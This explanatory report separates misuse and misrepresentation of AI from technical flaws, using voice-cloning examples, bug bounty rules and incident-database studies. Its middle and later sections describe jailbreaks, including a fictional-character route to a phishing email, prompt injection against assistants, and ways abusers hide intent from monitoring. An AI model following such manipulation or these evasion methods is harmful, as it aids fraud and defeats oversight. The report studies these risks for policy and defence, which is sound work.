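# Misuse and Misrepresentation of AI as Risks Distinct from Technical Vulnerability

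## What separates misuse and misrepresentation from a technical flaw

Misuse and misrepresentation are two ways people do harm with an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is working properly. In misuse, someone deliberately uses the system for a harmful purpose against its developer's intentions, as when a swindler has a chatbot draft letters to victims. In misrepresentation, someone presents the system or its output with a false claim about its origin, author, identity, reliability or maker. Both differ from a technical vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone make a system behave in ways its developer or operator did not allow. The difference matters mainly for remedies, because engineers can stop harm that depends on a flaw by repairing it, but a repair would not stop the swindler's letters, which did not depend on one.

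The developer builds a model, the deployer offers it in a product, and the user works with the product. One organization can hold two of these roles. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incident reports for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the example of OpenAI, which both develops and deploys ChatGPT. If OpenAI built a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, OpenAI would be the developer, the insurer the deployer, and the insurer's customers the users.

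### The test, applied to a voice-cloning service

One question does most of the work of telling the risks apart: would the harm remain if the system had no flaw?

A hypothetical company sells a voice-cloning service. A customer uploads a few minutes of someone's speech and types a text, and the service returns a recording of that voice reading it. An outsider finds a bug in the company's storage that lets anyone download a file by guessing its address, and downloads thousands of customers' recordings. The theft would fail without the bug, so the bug is a technical vulnerability.

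Even if a voice-cloning service's code has no bugs, a customer can upload a recording of her employer's conference talk, type an urgent request for a transfer to a new account, and play the resulting audio to the accounts office over the phone. The service works exactly as it does for an audiobook publisher. The harm occurs without a technical flaw, and the customer's purpose makes this misuse.

A customer could misrepresent AI output by generating an old man's voice reminiscing about a village dance in 1938 and giving the clip to a local archive as a genuine recording. The clip itself is unobjectionable, and it would deceive no one if it came with a note that software made it. The harm is a false item in the historical record, and it comes entirely from the customer's claim that the recording is genuine.

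| Version | Who intends the harm | Does the service work as designed? | What a remedy has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen recordings (technical vulnerability) | The outsider | No: the storage releases files to people without permission | The faulty code |
| Cloned employer (misuse) | The customer | Yes | Who can clone whose voice, or how the accounts office confirms a payment |
| False archive recording (misrepresentation) | Perhaps nobody, though the customer intends to deceive | Yes | What the archive and its listeners can find out about the clip's origin |

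The test depends on what counts as a flaw. A flaw here has to mean a departure from what the developer or operator set out to allow. If failing to block a harmful request were itself a flaw, every misuse would be a vulnerability and the test could not separate the two. A service designed to clone any voice a customer uploads has no flaw in this sense, however unwise the design.

A harm can remain without any technical flaw and still be neither misuse nor misrepresentation. Hoffmann describes "integration harm", in which a working system does damage only because of the setting in which it is used. An audit of Amazon's search engine, for example, found that it ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones. The algorithm was working normally and nobody was abusing it. To classify a harm as misuse or misrepresentation, one must also ask whether someone meant to do harm or made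 a false claim.

Those two answers are often the same person. The call in the employer's voice is both misuse of the cloning service and misrepresentation, since the caller falsely claims to be the employer. Both descriptions are useful because each suggests a different safeguard. The cloning company could have required proof of the employer's consent, and the accounts office could have called the employer back.

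### Why a patch has nothing to change

Ordinary software security has a settled routine for flaws. A researcher who finds one reports it privately to the company responsible. The company reproduces the problem, writes a patch and ships it to everyone who runs the software. The flaw then enters a public record, usually the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each flaw an identifier so that users can check whether they have the fix.

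Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out most of these steps in the May 2026 rules of its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Researchers must supply steps that reproduce the problem and a working proof of concept. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a good-faith report within three business days, validate it and fix the problem as far as is feasible. Researchers must not disclose the flaw until the company gives written confirmation. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a given vulnerability, and it pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. These payment rules make sense only if flaws can be counted and traced to a cause.

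The usual routine of reporting, reproducing, fixing and publishing a technical flaw doesn't work for fraud that uses a clone of an employer's voice. If a researcher reports that a customer can make a recording of someone else's voice asking for money, the company can reproduce this in a minute, because the product is designed to clone voices. But no change to the code would stop the fraud without also affecting legitimate uses such as audiobooks. Publishing a vulnerability entry would help nobody either, since the accounts office that received the call doesn't run the software and has no update to install.

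Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a 2025 version, draw much the same contrast. A security loophole requires a fix, while abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", which Google would rather protect than switch off. Its example is a social app that lets people look up which of their contacts are members. With no limit on lookups, a spammer can use the feature to build a huge database of targets. Google's answer is a quota. Companies can therefore change a product to limit misuse, but here the change restricts a feature that was already working. The quota makes abuse slower and more expensive, though a patient spammer with a short list can still get through.

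Restraints on general-purpose models also tend to interfere more with legitimate use, which a storage patch leaves unaffected. Hoffmann calls this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". A model lacks the context to recognise malicious intent, so a guardrail that stops it writing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) will probably stop it writing some honest emails too.

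### Where AI companies draw the line

Bounty programmes must define what they cover, so AI companies have had to write the distinction down. OpenAI wrote in the earlier rules of its security programme that safety problems in a model's answers "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It therefore paid researchers nothing for getting a model to write malicious code or explain how to do bad things, unless they could also show a verifiable effect on the security of a service. Anthropic's current public programme similarly covers infrastructure and code but excludes harmful content, invented facts and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block).

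Under Google's 2025 rules for abuse reports, whether a report qualified depended on whose account was harmed. A researcher who showed that a hidden instruction could alter a victim's account without the victim seeing it had a valid finding, but a user who jailbroke a chatbot in his own session earned nothing. In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate Google reward programme for AI. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that jailbreaks stayed outside its scope, although Google still wanted to hear about them.

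Microsoft sorts reports into two lists. The first contains vulnerabilities, which Microsoft rates by severity. For example, an attack that extracts another user's data without that user clicking on anything is "critical". The second contains content-related issues, which Microsoft investigates or declines without rating them. These include "Malicious Uses" and "Information Integrity", Microsoft's heading for false or misleading content that someone creates to deceive.

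The boundary has since shifted a little. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, such as ways of evading an account ban. It also accepts attacks in which third-party text hijacks an AI agent acting on a victim's behalf, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are still out of scope. For problems outside the listed categories, OpenAI looks for a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so even this abuse programme favours problems that have a specific fix.

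The one conspicuous exception is biology, where companies do treat some jailbreaks as flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of requests and draws out detailed information about biological threats. OpenAI (2026) runs a similar private programme and in July raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the ordinary ceiling for a critical security flaw in ChatGPT as lower, at $30,000 before bonuses, with up to $100,000 for exceptional findings. Anthropic's terms suggest that these jailbreaks count as flaws because they defeat a particular barrier, the Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system the company built to stop such answers. Jailbreaks that beat it on a fixed set of questions can be counted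 much as storage bugs can.

Bug bounty rules show where companies find the patching routine useful, but they don't determine what counts as a flaw. Companies have their own reasons for narrowing the scope, such as not wanting to sift through thousands of reports that a chatbot said something rude, so a defect can be real even if the company won't pay for reports of it.

### How researchers have divided the field

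Researchers drew this distinction gradually, and their categories do not match. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018), an early and influential survey, grouped threats by whether they endangered digital, physical or political security. It included both attacks that exploit weaknesses in AI systems and attacks that use AI as a tool. This grouping was reasonable for a forecast of threats, but it did not show which threats better engineering would remove.

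*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines misuse as any deliberate use of generative AI (models that produce text, images, sound or video) that may lead to harm, "as well as attacks on generative AI systems themselves". It divides the tactics into two classes. The first exploits what a system can do, and includes impersonating a real person, running invented personas and fabricating evidence. The second compromises the system, for instance by corrupting its training data or extracting the model. Nearly nine in ten of the cases the paper collected from media reports exploited capabilities. This report uses "misuse" more narrowly, to mean exploiting a system's capabilities against the developer's intentions, and treats an attack on the system as the exploitation of a vulnerability.

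*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts the risks of very capable future systems by a different principle, the source of the harm. It names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, the user intends the harm and the developer does not. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against the developer's intent. Mistakes are harms the system causes without knowing it, and structural risks arise from many parties interacting, with no single one at fault. Vulnerability is not among the four because a security hole is a route to harm rather than its source, and a malicious user may not need one.

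The 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev et al.), classifies attacks on generative systems by the attacker's objective. One objective is "misuse enablement", which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system's use. The scheme therefore covers misuse only when an attack makes it possible. A customer who clones her employer's voice with a service that has no such restriction has not attacked the system, so the scheme does not cover her. This omission follows from the report's subject and is not an error, but a reader who took its catalogue of attacks for a catalogue of AI risks would miss cases like hers.

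Hoffmann's scheme is the most useful of these here because it separates misuse from attack and draws on recorded incidents. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three involve intent to harm (harm by design, AI misuse and attacks on AI systems), and three do not (AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm). The harm-by-design category matters for defining misuse, because a customer who uses an app to "undress" women in photographs is not misusing it if its makers built it to do that. The developer and the user want the same thing, so nobody would operate a safeguard that relies on the developer's goodwill.

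None of these schemes gives misrepresentation its own class. Marchal and colleagues divide it among impersonation, falsification, counterfeits and invented personas. But they also found practices that fit badly under "misuse" because they are neither overtly malicious nor in breach of a product's terms, such as political campaigns that use generated media to flatter a candidate without disclosing it. The archive clip belongs with these. A developer who searched the customer's prompts for signs of harm would find a description of an old man talking about a dance. Misrepresentation can be wholly invisible when the system produces its output, which is a good reason to treat it separately.

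### Where the line gives trouble

Jailbreaks seem to be a counterexample to this distinction because they can involve both a technical flaw and misuse. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) reproduces one in which the user invents a novel about a persuasive character called Bob, lets the model develop him over a couple of prompts, and then asks for the email in which Bob gets Alice to send her credit card details for concert tickets. The user exploits a flaw in the model's safeguards to obtain a phishing email. Marchal and colleagues classify jailbreaking as a compromise of the system. Hoffmann classifies it as an attack, but adds that people often mount such attacks in order to misuse a model.

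The bypass and the use are separate parts of the event and don't need a single classification. The test measures how far the harm depends on the bypass. If the developer repairs this particular weakness, Bob's author can still ask, without any novel, for a cheerful marketing email about early access to tickets and add the sentence about the credit card himself, so the repair achieves very little. A repair could matter much more if it blocks detailed instructions for a biological weapon that the person can't get elsewhere. Microsoft (2024) reached a similar position from a practical perspective, arguing that a jailbreak should have no severity of its own because severity depends on what follows from it. A harmful answer is a limited incident if one user reads it and a worse one if it sets off automated actions.

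The "nowhere else" condition is hard to meet, however. Rescorla points out that anyone can download an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters are public, run it without the provider's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. For many tasks, a determined user can therefore respond to a repaired hosted model by switching to a somewhat weaker open-weight one. In those cases the hosted model did have a flaw, but the harm only partly depended on it.

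A deeper objection is that the definitions rely on intent, which is often unclear. Hoffmann concedes that intent is a spectrum, running from malice through recklessness and negligence to unforeseeable accident. Evidence of intent is also poor. Marchal and colleagues inferred motives from press coverage and call the result "an educated guess". Rescorla points out that models sometimes refuse innocent requests, so honest users learn to push back with lines like "I will get fired if you don't help", just as a manipulator would. People can also cause a loss without meaning any harm, as when someone clones the boss's voice for a birthday joke and a colleague acts on the message.

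All of this makes misuse harder to define, and even harder to separate from harm by design, since outsiders seldom know which model an app uses or what its makers intended. But the boundary between misuse and technical flaws does not change. The storage bug exists regardless of what anyone intended, and the service was working properly when it produced both the joke recording and the fraudulent one. Hoffmann keeps a yes-or-no division because intent shows whose conduct a remedy has to change, and this practical reason seems right. Where the law uses foreseeability instead of intent, borderline cases may be classified differently.

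The most damaging objection to defining a technical flaw as one a company can fix is that many flaws in AI models, like misuse and misrepresentation, cannot be patched. Conventional software follows rules that someone wrote, so an engineer can usually find the wrong one. A model's behaviour comes from training, and Hoffmann notes that an effective patch may not exist, may cost too much, may create new security problems, or may stop one attack but not close variants of it. Rescorla traces both spontaneous and attacker-induced misbehaviour to the same cause, the unpredictability of models on new inputs, and says that nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk.

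Misuse differs from a technical flaw in that nobody can specify what a repair should make the system do. This is a better dividing line than whether a problem can be patched, since some technical flaws may also resist patching. OpenAI's old phrase about "discrete bugs" described what was convenient for bug bounties more than a difference in kind. For example, an email assistant might obey an instruction hidden in an incoming message and forward the user's private correspondence. Engineers may be unable to prevent this reliably, but everyone can state the correct behaviour, which is to summarise the message and ignore the instruction. By contrast, suppose someone gives a voice-cloning tool a recording of an employer's conference talk and a typed request to read in the employer's voice. That person could be a swindler or an assistant whom the employer had asked to record the request. The tool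 should refuse the swindler and comply with the assistant, but nothing in the input distinguishes them, so even a more accurate model couldn't tell them apart.

The company could establish that fact by requiring the owner of the voice to read out a new sentence of consent before any cloning starts. This would stop some frauds. It would also mean that a customer who got past the check with a spliced recording had exposed a vulnerability that could be reported, reproduced and repaired, whereas without the check the same customer would simply be using the product. Every safeguard against misuse has this effect, because a way around it counts as a technical flaw. The universal jailbreaks that Anthropic and OpenAI pay for are flaws because they defeat barriers the companies built. Even a perfect consent check would do nothing about the archive clip, because the old man never existed and the company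 would have nobody to ask for consent.

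## What incident records show about each kind of harm

No public database sorts AI incidents into misuse, misrepresentation and technical vulnerability, so estimates of how common each one is have to come from studies that used other categories. The main figures from these studies seem to conflict, mostly because each study included different kinds of cases. In one collection, nearly nine in ten cases exploited a system's ordinary capabilities, while in another the most common cause was system failure.

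### Where the cases come from

Three public collections supply most of the evidence. Editors choose the cases for the AI Incident Database and for the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which clusters news reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the three use different definitions of an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, and the AIAAIC Repository accepts events that could have caused harm. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred.

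In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to tracker figures in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues pooled all three collections in September 2026, merged duplicates, and dropped OECD records in which no harm had occurred. This produced the largest count, 9,001 incidents since 2016. The two edited databases supplied 2,872 of these and the OECD monitor supplied 6,129, which is the number left after screening and not the monitor's own total.

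These databases have fields for the type of harm or the attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors to the AI Incident Database fill them in inconsistently. Researchers who want to count misuse incidents therefore have to read and classify the cases themselves.

### How much of the record is misuse

Marchal and colleagues collected only cases of generative AI misuse. They found 191 cases, reported between January 2023 and March 2024, using a proprietary tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites for signs of abuse, along with their own keyword search. Two researchers read each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

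One case could involve several tactics. The study's table of tactics and goals contains 249 entries, of which 219 (88%) are tactics that exploit what a system ordinarily does. Impersonating a real person was the most common tactic, with 55 entries (22%). Using AI to mass-produce or spread content, running invented personas and falsifying evidence each made up roughly 12% to 14%. The leading goals were influencing public opinion (27%), making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%), while harassment made up 6%. The paper describes the goal percentages as shares of cases, but the arithmetic shows that they are shares of the 249 entries.

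These numbers are out of date because they describe the image, voice and text tools of 2023 and early 2024. Only three of the 249 entries had a cyberattack as their goal. Company warnings give some idea of how concerns have changed since then. Allmendinger and colleagues found that only one company in their sample had told investors about the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks or weapons by the end of 2022, compared with 45% by the third quarter of 2026.

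In Hoffmann's random sample of 200 incidents, by contrast, AI failure (errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output) played a part in 89, more than any other mechanism. In another 48, almost a quarter of the sample, Hoffmann could not tell whether a user had misused someone else's model or the developer had built the system to do harm. The incident reports therefore cannot be used to calculate an exact share for misuse.

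The two studies are compatible. Marchal and colleagues' definition of misuse excludes accidents and malfunctions in which nobody deliberately did anything harmful. A wrongful arrest caused by faulty face recognition therefore belongs in Hoffmann's sample but not in theirs (the database holds at least eleven such incidents). Their "nearly nine in ten" is the share of generative AI misuse cases that did not involve an attack on the system, not the share of all AI harms that are misuse.

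A later sample suggests more misuse, but the evidence is too weak to show a rise since Hoffmann's sample. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%) and unreliable outputs for 36 (27%). However, Huwyler's "misuse" includes jailbreaks and prompt injection (text written to override a model's instructions), which Hoffmann counts as attacks. The paper also contradicts itself, because its methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and bias as the most common problems.

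Allmendinger and colleagues provide the broadest estimate. They placed each incident in one of the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Two language models did the coding, and on 100 incidents the main one agreed closely with a human coder (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The category "malicious actors and misuse" took in 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents, or 43%. It combines three risk types:

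- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale
- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm
- fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, including intimate deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings of a real person)

The coders first sorted incidents by who drove the harm, and an incident went into this category if a person deliberately used AI to cause harm, whatever the tool's makers had intended. The category therefore includes images from apps built to "undress" women, although these are cases of harm by design and not misuse in the sense used here. The researchers separately recorded whether each use departed from the provider's intended purpose, which is closer to the definition of misuse, but the 43% is not based on that label. The figure is best read as the share of recorded incidents in which somebody set out to do harm with AI.

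| Study | Cases | Deliberate harm | Failures without intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | 191 media-reported cases of generative AI misuse, January 2023 to March 2024 | All cases, by definition | Excluded |
| Hoffmann | 200 random incidents from the AI Incident Database | 48 undecided between misuse and harm by design, plus confirmed cases | 89 linked to AI failure |
| Huwyler | 133 incidents from the same database, May to November 2025 | 81 (61%), with jailbreaks included | 36 (27%) unreliable outputs |
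| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 incidents from three databases, 2016 to September 2026 | 3,828 (43%) | 13% under system safety and failures, with more under bias and false information |

### Attacks that needed a flaw

These records contain far fewer cases of an outsider exploiting a vulnerability. Of the 249 entries in Marchal and colleagues' table, 30 were attacks on AI systems, and 28 of those were research or testing. The two real-world cases were a tool that lets artists invisibly alter their pictures to spoil any model trained on them without permission, and a chatbot that offered users uncensored answers, neither of which closely resembles a break-in. The researchers warn that the true number may be higher, because people can jailbreak a model without publicity.

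Hoffmann found a similar pattern in the AI Incident Database, where most recorded attacks are experiments. In one, researchers showed they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer into the oncoming lane. When attackers did cause real harm, they were usually bypassing a generative model's safeguards to misuse it.

More damaging attacks have since appeared. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a case from April 2026 in which hackers took over other people's Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link them to email addresses the hackers supplied. The accounts included those of the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House, and some turned up for sale. This harm depended on a flaw, since proper identity checks by the assistant would have stopped it. One case cannot show how common such attacks have become, but it is a reason not to treat the old count of two as current.

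### Misrepresentation hidden in other categories

The tactics in Marchal and colleagues give a rough estimate of how common misrepresentation is. Impersonation, invented personas, falsified evidence and counterfeits all rest on a false claim, and together they make up 118 of the 249 entries, or 47%. Most of these entries are also misuse, so adding the figure to a misuse total would double-count them. False claims about identity or origin seem to be a large part of how people do harm with generative AI.

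The larger study splits misrepresentation between categories according to how much is known about the maker. Allmendinger and colleagues class a fabricated political video as disinformation if a campaign, a state or a named political group produced it. They class a single political fake with no identified maker as "false or misleading information", the same type as a chatbot's unintended error. That type belongs to a broader group called "system failures", so an anonymous forgery can be counted as a system failure even though the image generator did exactly what its user asked.

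All of these counts also leave out deceptions that nobody has detected. The invented recording of a village dance would stay in the archive as local history and enter a database only after somebody exposed it.

### What companies tell their investors

Company filings show whether companies had publicly acknowledged the risks seen in incident databases. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed AI systems involved in incidents. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. They counted an incident as disclosed if the company's next regular filing named the same risk type, or if the company reported the incident in a filing.

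Half of the 1,901 incidents belonged to a risk type that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. Filings named the relevant risk type for 67% of incidents classed as "system failures" and 2% of those classed as "social system harms". The risk types under "system failures" are security vulnerabilities and attacks, false or misleading information, and lack of capability or robustness. "Social system harms" covers pollution of the information ecosystem, disinformation and surveillance, and the centralisation of power.

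The 67% and 2% figures therefore do not compare technical flaws with misuse. Fraud, a clear case of misuse, falls in neither group. Companies failed to disclose the risk type in 42% of fraud incidents, a better record than for privacy or discrimination. They disclosed AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons at about the same rate as system failures, but failed to disclose the risk type in 62 of 64 incidents involving disinformation and surveillance.

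The authors think the difference depends on who can make the company pay. A customer whose data leaked can complain or sue, whereas disinformation harms the public at large and seldom gives any one person a claim. The fraud figures fit this explanation only partly. Many of those cases involved scammers who, for example, ran deepfake advertisements on Facebook, so the people who were cheated bore the loss, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. The study covered disclosures but not costs, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

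The size of the gap also depends on the method. A sentence as general as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure, so the 67% is generous. Matching incidents to filings by seven broad domains instead of 24 risk types lowered the share of social system harms that went undisclosed from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stayed at 33%. This narrowed the gap from 65 percentage points to 25.

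Misuse is also underrepresented in this comparison, making up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 with filings. One reason is that the records for 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents do not identify any organisation that provided or deployed the AI. For example, a newspaper can report that a caller used a cloned voice without anyone knowing whose software cloned it. The comparison also leaves out privately held companies such as OpenAI, which the authors link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

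### What the press leaves out

A rising incident count does not by itself show that AI is becoming more harmful. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count runs together: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be reported. Roughly,

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported.

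If the use of voice cloning doubled and journalists became 50% more likely to cover each fraud, the number of recorded frauds would triple, even though each use would be no more dangerous than before.

The count also depends on what one entry contains. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Three of the twelve were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, and these presumably account for almost all of the conversations. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the number of harms they represented rose several thousandfold, mostly because the source changed.

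According to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse ones. Hoffmann suspects that misuse is over-represented relative to the less visible harm a working system can do in the wrong setting, because generative AI abuse has been so prominent in public debate.

The press record probably contains too many celebrity deepfakes and too few ordinary frauds, though nobody knows by how much. Covert misuse is less likely to be recorded than visible misuse. Before a cloned-voice fraud can enter a database, the victim has to notice the loss, suspect that AI was involved and tell someone who publishes it. An accounts clerk who believes she really spoke to her employer may never notice the loss. A phishing email written by a chatbot looks like any other phishing email. Marchal and colleagues also give the example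 of criminals who use AI to disguise malicious code so that it slips past filters. In this case no human audience sees the AI's work, and a company that discovers it may keep quiet.

### What AI companies can add

The companies that run the models can see some misuse that journalists miss. Hoffmann cites reports by Microsoft and OpenAI that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing and other deception aimed at the defence, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency sectors. The targets would have seen only the messages, but the provider could see the requests behind them and the accounts that made those requests.

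According to Sidhu and colleagues, this monitoring starts with automated classifiers that screen requests and answers as they pass through. Slower, more thorough checks then examine the conversations the classifiers flagged, and periodic log reviews look for patterns that both missed. A company's threat report can therefore document methods, and sometimes the people behind them, in more detail than a victim could.

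A company's report on misuse cannot establish how common misuse is, because the company can report only the abuse it detected. Automated detection has gaps even for ordinary faults. In a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the problems. A provider also cannot monitor someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, and it often cannot track its own model's output once the user copies it elsewhere. For example, it may know that a user drafted a thousand fraudulent messages but not whether any recipient paid.

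Companies also decide what to publish. In the SEC filings that Allmendinger and colleagues examined, companies reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that legal duties to report AI incidents were still narrow in May 2026 and did not require the reports to be public. Outsiders therefore have little to check a threat report against. If a company bans fewer accounts this year than last, abuse may have fallen, detection may have weakened, or the abusers may have moved to another model.

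## How users turn working AI systems to harm

Even a complete count of incidents would not measure how much harm AI had added, because many of the people in the records would have committed some fraud or theft anyway. Measuring that requires following a misuse from start to finish to see which steps AI changed. The sequence has six parts, all of them necessary for harm: the user's aim, access to an AI system, a capability that serves the aim, an output, an action in the world, and a victim.

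### From an aim to a victim

Suppose a swindler wants small firms to pay invoices for timber they never ordered. The aim is his own. To get access to AI, he can open an account with a chatbot provider, download an open-weight model, or use someone else's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on operations the company had shut down, describes a political hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. A thief with such a key pays nothing, and the provider sees his activity under the customer's name.

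A swindler can use an AI system's skill at writing business letters, which is dual use, meaning that it serves good and bad ends alike. The system writes a letter that mentions the target firm's recent building work. Everything after that happens outside the chat window, and there is a victim only if the firm's bookkeeper pays. The swindler has to send the letter from a believable address, answer the phone when the bookkeeper calls with a question, and keep a bank account open long enough to withdraw the money.

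AI helps scammers a great deal with writing a fraudulent letter but hardly at all with the bank account they need to receive the money, which limits how much it can add to the fraud. If banks stop half of the payments, even a letter that fooled every reader would bring in money at most half the time.

### Why each request can look ordinary

A swindler can use a chatbot to prepare a fraud without asking for anything that looks fraudulent. He might ask one day for a summary of a timber merchant's website, the next for a polite reminder about an overdue invoice, and later for a German translation and a table of building firms with their addresses. Honest bookkeepers make the same requests. The reminder is criminal because the account number on it isn't the merchant's, and he can type in the false number himself after closing the chatbot. He can also split the requests between two or three providers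 so that no single provider sees them all.

Romance-baiting is an extreme case, in which a scammer courts or befriends a stranger over weeks of messages and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them trafficked into the job. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding strangers and winning their trust. Senior staff took over when it was time for the victim to invest. A chatbot doing the junior work would mostly receive requests to be friendly. The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular content filters, which caught none of them.

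A user can also disguise a request that attracts attention. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic and had Claude write job descriptions and rules for scoring staff articles. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the weighting but gave it a neutral name.

A request for a program that steals passwords is suspicious, although professional security testers sometimes need such programs too. The frauds are harder to detect because they involve requests for letters, translations and small talk, which people also want for ordinary reasons.

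### How to measure what AI adds

Uplift is expected harm with AI minus expected harm without it, where

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

A swindler working without AI might research and write 50 tailored letters a day. If 2% of them lead to a payment, he has one victim a day. With a model, he might send 5,000 letters a day without checking them. Even if these are clumsier and the success rate halves to 1%, he has 50 victims a day. If each victim loses $1,000, expected harm rises from $1,000 to $50,000 a day, an uplift of $49,000. The success rate would have to fall to 0.02%, or one letter in 5,000, before AI stopped adding harm.

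| Invented case | Letters a day | Chance of success | Victims a day | Daily loss at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 2% | 1 | $1,000 |
| With AI | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | $50,000 |
| With AI, when he can handle only ten payments a day | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 | $10,000 |

The example overstates the swindler's likely gains. At 5,000 letters a day, he needs well over a million new targets a year, and email filters are more likely to flag his messages. He also has to take the phone calls and move the money. If he can handle only ten payments a day, the uplift drops to $9,000, because AI has sped up an earlier step but not this one.

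Attempts don't always matter this much. With a fabricated sexual image of a real person, for example, a single success can do severe damage.

The uplift from AI also depends on what "without AI" means. A swindler who would otherwise have hired a good copywriter gains less from AI than one who would have sent letters full of mistakes. For a company deciding whether to release a new model, the baseline includes the models people can already get, so the uplift from that release is smaller than the uplift from AI as a whole.

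*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same formula to nine cyberattack scenarios, adding a factor for the number of attackers. It uses threat data and past cases to estimate each factor for attackers without AI, then estimates how the factor would change if they had help from an AI system with a given score on tests of hacking skill. Nine human experts estimated these changes for one scenario, and language models playing experts did so at larger scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time raised expected damage. No single factor accounted for most of the rise, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

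The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. One reason for caution is that the human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many attempts an attacker makes in a year, than about the chance that an attack succeeds. In the swindler's case, the number of attempts accounts for the whole effect, so the most important factor is also one of the hardest to estimate.

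### Data theft

The data thieves in Anthropic's September report relied on stolen passwords and on technical flaws in their victims' systems. Claude did programming and analysis for them much as it does for other customers.

Several cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to reach the data of roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

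The hacker with the stolen API keys was a single French speaker who targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. One set of stolen data contained about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker then combined stolen data from many sources into a search site where anyone could look up people connected with a political movement by name. In the formula's terms, AI seems to have raised both the number of attempts one person could make and the damage from each success, since a searchable site exposes people more than a collection of files does.

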